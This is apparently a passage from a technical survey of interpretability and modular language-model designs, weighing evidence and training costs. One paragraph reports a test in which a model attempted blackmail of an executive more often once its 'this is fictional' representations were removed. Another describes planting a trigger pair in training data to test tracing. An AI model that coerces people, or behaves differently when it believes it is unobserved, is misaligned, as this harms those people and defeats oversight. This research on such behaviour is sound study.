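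Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts by design. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In Mixtral, an open model released in December 2023, there was no obvious division of experts by topic, such as biology or law. The router seemed to respond more to grammar and formatting. In OLMoE, which has many more and smaller experts, some did mostly handle particular kinds of text, such as code. These findings come from counting which experts the router chose, so they do not show how well the model would do without a given expert.

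Gurnee and colleagues report an ablation whose effect depended on the kind of task rather than its topic. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step fell from near-perfect to almost zero at the strongest setting. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

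They also removed the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying these directions from one token to another. The model then reported planted concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. In ordinary text, the most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they removed random heads. The effect was selective, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of clearly separated modules.

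### Same picture, different insides

A network can produce exactly the right output and still have badly organised parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) showed this with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the image.

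Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced altered versions for others to choose from. One of these networks had gradually come to draw a skull. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train a network of the same kind to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were practically identical. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once.

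Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because one part affects things that should be independent. Testing the output could not have detected either problem.

They suggest that large models trained by gradient descent may have the same fault, but the experiment does not show this. Training a network to draw a single skull does not reward it for learning that a mouth can open. A language model sees the same words and facts in many combinations, which should reward it for representing them separately. The Picbreeder skull also evolved through a long series of other images, and that history may explain the difference more than the training method does.

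### When modules specialise

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, worked out mathematically when parts of a network should specialise. Their simplest example has eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. An agent receives these three features and the object's index, a separate input that identifies its position. It must output a sequence of left and right turns that depends on the features, and an action unique to each object.

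The agent could learn the turns from the features or memorise them by index. Memorising them requires seeing all eight objects, but three can be enough to learn them from the features if those three differ in the right ways. A random set of three is enough 57% of the time, and a random set of four 91% of the time. Using the features alone therefore generalises much better, but both methods work perfectly once the agent has seen every object.

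An ordinary network ends up using a mixture of both. For $n$ features and $k$ copies of the index, each with strength $r$, the equations imply that the share of the turn signal that comes from the features is

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + kr^2}$$

With three features and one index of strength 1, the features' share is 8/9 and the index's share is 1/9. If the index is twice as strong, the features' share drops to 2/3. The index's share doesn't help with an object the agent has never seen. The network could have relied only on the features, which would have been better, but nothing in gradient descent pushed it to do so.

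Splitting the network into modules solves the problem only if the split exactly matches the task's structure. A module that receives the three features and outputs the turns has to use the features. But a separate module for the turns makes no difference if it still receives the index, because the formula does not depend on the network's other outputs. Someone therefore has to know the right division beforehand, or the network has to learn it.

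The theory may help explain why mixture-of-experts models do not divide neatly by topic, since all the experts in a layer can receive the same mixed activations. It strictly applies only to linear networks, which are far simpler than transformers. However, Jarvis and colleagues found the same pattern in a nonlinear network that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999. The theory also assumes that nothing else in training favours one division over another. In language models, the need to combine the same facts in many ways may favour some divisions, as the swaps between France and China suggest.

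### More than one explanation fits

Even a network with clear parts can have several correct-looking explanations. Suppose a small network has to decide whether exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It has four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a)$$

$$h_3 = a+b, \quad h_4 = \max(0, a+b-1)$$

It answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is above 0.5.

| $a, b$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Total | Answer |
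|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If a researcher keeps only $h_1$ and $h_2$, the network still gets every answer right, and the researcher may conclude that it checks whether one input is larger than the other. A second researcher who keeps only $h_3$ and $h_4$, a circuit that shares no units with the first, sees the same perfect score and may conclude that the network counts the ones and makes a correction when there are two.

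Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation of small networks that compute logical functions to check how often more than one fits. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted and one algorithm could fit in several places.

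Some of this is harmless. In the example above, the network does both things, and either researcher could discover this by checking what the other units do. Several interpretations of the *same* circuit are a more serious problem, because they can give its parts conflicting meanings.

Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the hierarchical equality task. In the first algorithm, $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each pair of objects matches, and the answer is "yes" if they are equal. In the second, $D_1$ also records whether the first pair matches, but $D_2$ works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output just copies $D_2$. These look like different algorithms, since $D_1$ has no effect on the second one's answer, while $B_1$ does affect the first one's. But a relabelling turns one into the other:

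$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = 1 \text{ if } D_1 = D_2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For example, if the first pair matches and the second doesn't, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $B_2$ is correctly 0. Intervening on $B_1$ in the first algorithm corresponds to changing $D_1$ and $D_2$ together in the second. Whether the two algorithms count as different therefore depends on which interventions and relabellings a researcher allows.

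### A mapping that does the work

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm if they may use any mapping between the two. Causal abstraction tests whether interventions on a network match interventions on an algorithm. Without limits on the mapping, this test could not show which algorithm a network implements.

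The reason is easiest to see with a network and an algorithm that give the same answers:

1. If every input produces different activations in some layer, those activations identify the input, like a serial number.
2. The mapping can look up the input and assign whatever values the algorithm's variables have for it.
3. A swap may combine the value of one variable from one input with the value of another variable from a second. The algorithm then gives a definite answer, and the mapping needs activations to represent this combination.
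4. As long as some unused activations lead the rest of the network to that answer, the mapping can assign those.

A flexible enough mapping can make every swap agree with the algorithm, even when the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random parameters, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible enough mapping, the swaps still matched the algorithm 100% of the time.

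Philosophers faced this problem with an old proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's steps. Critics replied that if any matching is allowed, even a rock carries out every computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, these "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers to look for stricter criteria.

One restriction is to allow only simple mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. This blocks the lookup trick but assumes that networks store their variables in simple directions. If a network stored the hour of the day around a circle, a researcher who allowed only one direction per variable would miss it.

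Geiger and colleagues argue that it is better to judge explanations by how well they generalise and predict. Hierarchical equality with three shapes has 81 possible inputs. A lookup table built from 40 of them gives no predictions for the other 41, whereas a real explanation should predict the effects of swaps on inputs that weren't used to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reach a similar position by treating explanation as a kind of compression. The table grows with every new input, while the rule "compare the pairs, then compare the results" stays the same length.

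This reply rules out the lookup table, but perhaps not every flexible mapping. A powerful enough mapping could learn to compare the objects itself, using the untrained network's activations only as a record of the input, and it would work on new inputs too. Researchers therefore also need to show that the network, not the mapping, performs the computation. They can run the same search on a network with random parameters, as Geiger and Wu's team did for their rotations. If the explanation fits that network equally well, it doesn't explain anything the trained network has learned.

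### How much current methods explain

Developers' own accounts suggest that their methods explain only a small part of what large models do. Anthropic said that the features it published for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. Finding all of them with the same method would have taken far more computation than training the model. Also in 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

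Anthropic reported in 2025 that attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time, gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The graphs also did not explain why attention heads read from one token rather than another.

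The J-lens needs much less computation, only one matrix multiplication per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues used it on larger models. In one test, they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the directions were removed. Nanda considers this kind of experiment less reliable than the single-answer swaps, but if the result holds, the lens can find causes of important decisions.

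It does not measure coverage, though. The 70% success rate comes from questions chosen because they have one clear hidden step, and accounting for less than 10% of the variation in activations does not mean accounting for less than 10% of behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space or interpret some of the words it produces, and that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. Nanda adds that the lens shows which intermediate results a model has stored, but not how the model computed them.

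## What built-in explanation and modularity deliver and cost

Tools for interpreting a trained network still explain only part of what it does, so several teams have trained language models with interpretable parts from the start. To judge these models, we need to know how much capability they lose compared with ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute, and whether changing an interpretable part changes the output as the explanation predicts.

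### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. In the original version, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one function turns the input $x$ into concept scores $c$, and another turns those scores into the answer $y$:

$$c = \phi(x), \qquad y = \psi(c)$$

A network that identifies birds might first score an image for "red breast" and "thick beak", then add up the evidence for each species. Training it requires correct labels for the concepts as well as the species. A person who disagrees with a score can change it and see how that affects the answer.

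A strict bottleneck loses any information that its concepts leave out. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs that add a side channel $z$ to carry unnamed information, so that $y = f(c, z)$. This recovers accuracy, but the named concepts $c$ then explain only part of the answer. A language model has to predict words about every subject, so it can hardly do without a side channel.

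### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released the largest model of this kind in February 2026. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, so it learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

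The concept module sits between the transformer and the final step that turns activations into token scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it as follows. For activations $h$, the module computes a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of about 33,700 named concepts, and a strength $u_j$ for each of roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself. Every concept has its own direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module adds them up:

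$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to capture. The score of a token $y$ with output weights $W_y$ is then

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} + W_y \cdot \hat{u} + W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

so named concept $i$ contributes $k_i \, (W_y \cdot K_i)$. If the word "verdict" has a score of 10, for example, 4 might come from a concept for court procedure, 3 from other named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual.

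The names came from a labelling system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, the researchers grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data. Each label applies to a whole passage, so training rewards the model for detecting the concept anywhere in it. If a concept has a strength of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 at the rest, the passage's score for that concept is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

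Madsen and colleagues also checked the names with people, who saw only the words most strongly associated with each concept. These raters scored how well Atlas's names fitted the words at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But when people had to name the concepts themselves, they thought the words formed a recognisable concept only 55% of the time.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

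Whether the concepts affect the output depends on training, which encourages the model to use them by randomly dropping out part of the residual and by penalising errors in the named concepts. Neither a fitting name nor the exact sum is evidence that a concept affects the output. The residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the parts would add up to $h$ even if every concept direction were random.

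Madsen and colleagues measure the result with *concept contribution*, the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module. It was 87.6% after the full 1.35 trillion tokens. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much the named ones contribute. It is also calculated from absolute values. Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 11/12, or 92%, yet removing the residual would halve the score from 2 to 1.

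Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model's performance on those tasks did not depend mainly on the residual. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how much the model can do with only the named ones.

A named concept may also encode information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but its name would mislead a reader.

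The main intervention test adds a concept's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model then scores the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses the concept and how well it reads. The table gives average scores for 72 randomly chosen concepts, first after 1.2 trillion training tokens and then after a further 150 billion.

| Method | Tokens of training | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
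|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.2 trillion | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.2 trillion | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.2 trillion | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.35 trillion | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The directions clearly have a causal effect on the text, but steering did no better on the combined score than describing the concept in the earlier version's prompt.

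The failures in the earlier version are more worrying. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly the researchers added their directions, so an explanation read from the bottleneck would have left out the concept they had just injected. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such injections in training, and in the last stage they trained the model to activate an injected concept and to favour words associated with it. This makes the model easier to control, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts listed for an ordinary sentence are the ones that produced it, because no concept is injected in that case.

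A better test would start with ordinary outputs. Researchers could set the concept that contributes most to an output to zero and see whether the text changes in the way the concept's name suggests. They would have to keep the residual fixed, because it would otherwise restore the original activations. As a control, they could remove a different concept with an equally large contribution.

Even a perfect result would explain only the final step. If Steerling answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a concept for Texas might appear in the explanation, but the transformer layers that identified the state would be as hard to interpret as those in any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

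The bottleneck is also not a causal model of the world, because its concepts contribute separately, with no causal links between them. Raising a concept for rain, for example, does not by itself raise one for wet streets. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds causal links between concepts, but the networks it tested were not generalist models.

### What the concepts cost

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), from Guide Labs, describes the overhead of the concept module as a "fixed tax". The company trained models of three sizes with and without the module, and each pair had nearly the same accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training. The module in these models had no residual. In later tests with 1-billion-parameter models, leaving out the residual reduced capability enough that the company decided to keep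 it. A strict bottleneck, with no residual, therefore seems to reduce capability more than the one in Steerling.

In their August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues make a broader claim, which is again the company's own. They trained ordinary and concept versions of two kinds of language model over a thousandfold range of computing power, and they conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

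Their evidence is encouraging but does not quite establish this. The list of named concepts stays the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% at 8 billion. This worsens the results of the smallest concept models and makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The fitted curves even imply that, with unlimited computing power, the concept models would reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones (1.19 against 1.86 for models that predict the next token). Madsen and colleagues accept that their slopes are probably too steep.

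They also used the small models to predict Steerling's loss. The prediction was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so nothing went badly wrong at the larger size. But the forecast was for concept models, so this doesn't show how Steerling compares with an ordinary model.

The full-size comparison is between Steerling and models from other developers that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind LLaMA 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, while LLaMA 3 8B averaged 55.4%. Some of these gaps must come from the difference in computing power and data. Measuring how much comes from the concepts would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module.

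Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become easier to interpret as they grow. Their four measures improved with computing power, but not steadily over Steerling's own training. One of them measures the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. It rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, then fell to 1.55 after further training. Instruction tuning raised it again to 2.86, so the version that people would talk to has the least cleanly separated concepts.

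### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task, replacing the activations of everything outside it with their average values. One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The model's circuit for this detects a quotation mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses an attention head to copy that information to the end of the text. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models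 with a similar loss.

The causal evidence here is unusually good because it shows that the quotation circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails the task when only the circuit's few connections are removed. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the earlier network that checks whether exactly one input is 1.

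This clarity requires far more computation. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, cite an estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary ones. The OpenAI researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### The ParityTransformer

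Mack and colleagues looked for a less demanding compromise with their ParityTransformer, which makes activations sparse instead of weights. Before each feed-forward block, a bottleneck rewrites the activations as a short list of active features, chosen from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder produces a similar list after the model has been trained, but the ParityTransformer's feed-forward blocks receive only this list, so they cannot use anything missing from it.

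Storing a direction for every feature at every layer would take too much memory, so the ParityTransformer calculates each direction from the feature's number. Each coordinate depends on whether a certain subset of the number's binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones.

Take feature 6, or 110 in binary, in a space with four dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate looks at the first bit, the second at the second bit, the third at both of those, and the fourth at the first and third bits. They count 1, 1, 2 and 1 ones. Odd counts give a minus sign and even counts a plus sign, so the direction is

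$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1, -1, 1, -1)$$

In the real model, which has 2,048 dimensions, the bit selections are chosen so that any two directions are within about 3 degrees of a right angle. The network learns to use these fixed directions during training. Nobody names them beforehand, so people still have to infer what a feature means from the text that activates it. In Steerling, by contrast, features have names before training, but researchers have to check their causal role afterwards.

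The larger ParityTransformer, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process. Training therefore takes about 6.7 × 1.22 ≈ 8 times as long. For the smaller version, with 205 million parameters, it takes about 9.4 × 1.47 ≈ 14 times as long. The larger model's smaller overhead is encouraging, but two sizes are not enough to show a trend.

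Mack and colleagues tested the features by editing them to change the model's answers on three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name. They had to edit fewer features than with sparse autoencoders on an ordinary model. Steering with the features also expressed the target concept more strongly (a peak score of about 0.23, against 0.18) and damaged the writing less.

Although the network certainly uses these features, an automated test found them harder to describe in words than features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Attention also remains unexplained, because the bottleneck covers only the feed-forward blocks. When the researchers put the bottleneck before attention instead, the model predicted about as well but was harder to interpret.

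They also tested whether a model's features could help trace a behaviour to its training data. They trained a model to follow "deploy" with "confidential" by planting the pair in 1,024 places in its data, then used its features to search 12,900 documents for the 100 that contained the pair. The features did roughly as well as those from sparse autoencoders, without the need to train any. But precision was low for every method, so tracing a small change in behaviour to its source remains difficult.

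### The Dual-Stream Transformer

An ordinary transformer adds the results of attention and of the feed-forward blocks to the same list of activations, which makes it hard to tell who contributed what. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep two lists:

$$x = x_t + x_e$$

Only attention writes to the token stream $x_t$, and only the feed-forward blocks write to the context stream $x_e$, but both can read the sum of the two streams. The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest setting, they exchange none through these updates. In the setting that Kerce and Fox recommend, a single number controls how much passes from one head to another, so a model with six heads has a table of 36 numbers that people can inspect.

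The test used a model with 29 million parameters, trained on school materials. The recommended setting raised the loss by 2.5%, from 2.42 to 2.48, and the strictest raised it by 8%, to 2.62. However, the baseline already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the streams raised the loss by about 3%, so the recommended design probably raises the loss by closer to 6% in total over a single-stream model.

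Small percentages of loss can stand for a lot of computing power. In the ordinary next-token models of Madsen and colleagues, the loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$, where $C$ is the computing power. If the same were true here, making up for a 2.5% higher loss would take

$$1.025^{1/0.060} \approx 1.5$$

times as much computing power. An 8% higher loss would take about 3.6 times as much, and a 6% higher loss about 2.6 times. This is only a rough conversion, since the data and the model sizes were very different.

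Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn to test whether the two have separate functions. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This shows that the model uses both streams, but not that each has the function its name suggests, because removing any important part of a network raises the loss. It would be more convincing to find one task where performance drops mainly without the token stream and another where it drops mainly without the context stream.

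Kerce and Fox also replaced the token stream with random word vectors. By their figures, this raised the loss by 28%, compared with 36% for removing the stream, although they write that the replacement did more harm.

Their remaining test forced each attention head to concentrate almost entirely on one token. The loss rose by 16% to 27%, depending on the design, but the models still produced usable text. They take this as a sign that the models learned discrete steps rather than careful blends of many tokens, which is plausible, though the test does not identify those steps.

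### Modules for separate causal mechanisms

Schölkopf's principle of independent mechanisms would suggest giving each causal mechanism its own module, but none of these designs tries to do so. Gendron and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (2024). Their model had a router that sent each input to one of several specialised modules, and it also had a shared module for knowledge that applies everywhere. Training discouraged the modules from storing the same information.

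As the principle predicts, the design could improve performance on abstract and causal reasoning puzzles that differed from those in training. But the researchers also found that the underlying language model already had mechanisms that worked across different kinds of puzzle and changed little during fine-tuning, so the new modules were not the only source of generalisation.

The experiment used an earlier generation of models, and it does not show that the modules matched real causal mechanisms. Jarvis and colleagues' theory suggests that dividing a model into modules helps only if the division fits the structure of the task. A stronger test would change one known mechanism and check whether only one module needed retraining.

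### Explicit models, hybrids and Scientist AI

AERA stores causes and effects as small, readable models. Nivel and colleagues had it observe two people holding a simulated television interview about recycling everyday objects. After about 20 hours, it could take either person's part, using speech and pointing gestures. It had learned on its own when to speak and how to put sentences together.

AERA began with very little code about the task, and its designers could inspect the models behind each action. But its conversation covered a single topic with a vocabulary of only about 100 words. Comparing it with a language model at equal computing power would not make sense, because AERA cannot attempt most of the same tasks.

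Hybrid systems have had much more success in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic program that derives every consequence of a geometric diagram. When the program cannot find a proof, the language model suggests a new point or line to add. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the symbolic program alone solved 14.

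Every step in the system's proofs follows from stated rules, so a reader can check them without trusting the network. A proof explains why the theorem is true but not why the network suggested a particular line, which no one needs to know to accept the proof. This approach works much less well for a medical question, where no program can check the reasoning from start to finish.

The symbolic part is also not always necessary for high scores. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. A hybrid's lasting advantage may be that its answers are easy to check.

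Scientist AI has fewer results so far. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposed the system but did not report training one. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop it. In an earlier paper on the guardrail idea, he and others derived limits on the probability that an action causes harm and tested them on a toy gambling problem. Neither paper gives a training cost or an intervention test that can be compared with Steerling's.

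### Equal compute, equal tasks

The table compares the four language models whose developers have measured a cost.

| Model | Largest size | Cost compared with an ordinary model | What interventions have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Small and constant, by the company's own estimate from smaller models | Adding a concept's direction changes the text, but some rarer concepts failed to register in an earlier version |
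| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the training computation | Circuits for simple tasks are both sufficient and necessary |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | About 8 times the training cost | Editing a few features changes answers on three tasks |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million parameters | 2.5% or 8% higher loss, plus about 3% for splitting the streams | Both streams matter, but their separate roles are unproven |

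Among the designs tested at a large scale, the one with the least overhead explains only the last step of its computation. The design with the clearest circuits has the most overhead. But each team chose its own tasks and tests, so we can't tell from the table whether explanation has to add a lot of overhead.

To find out, a developer would have to train two models on the same data with the same total computation, one ordinary and one with built-in explanations. The total should include the computation used to label concepts, which can be small. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running Atlas's 0.6-billion-parameter labeller over 1.5 trillion tokens would add only 2% or 3% to Steerling's training computation. The developer would then run both models on the same tests, including some in which a spurious correlation from training no longer holds.

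The explanations would need an equally fair comparison. Researchers would pick outputs at random and use each explanation to predict what will happen when they remove or replace the part it names. They would then make that change, along with a control change of the same size elsewhere in the network. The ordinary model should have the best available post-hoc tools. If it costs less to train to the same standard, the money saved should go towards running them. For example, a ParityTransformer that costs eight times as much to train has to beat an ordinary model with the cost of seven ordinary training runs spent on interpretability research.

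If the built-in explanations predicted the changes better and the two models were equally capable, the better explanations would have come with no loss of capability. A capability gap that stayed the same at every size would support Guide Labs' description of a fixed tax, while a widening gap would mean that frontier developers have to give up more and more capability to use such designs. To distinguish a constant gap from a widening one, the experiment would need matched pairs at several sizes, up to the scale of current frontier models.
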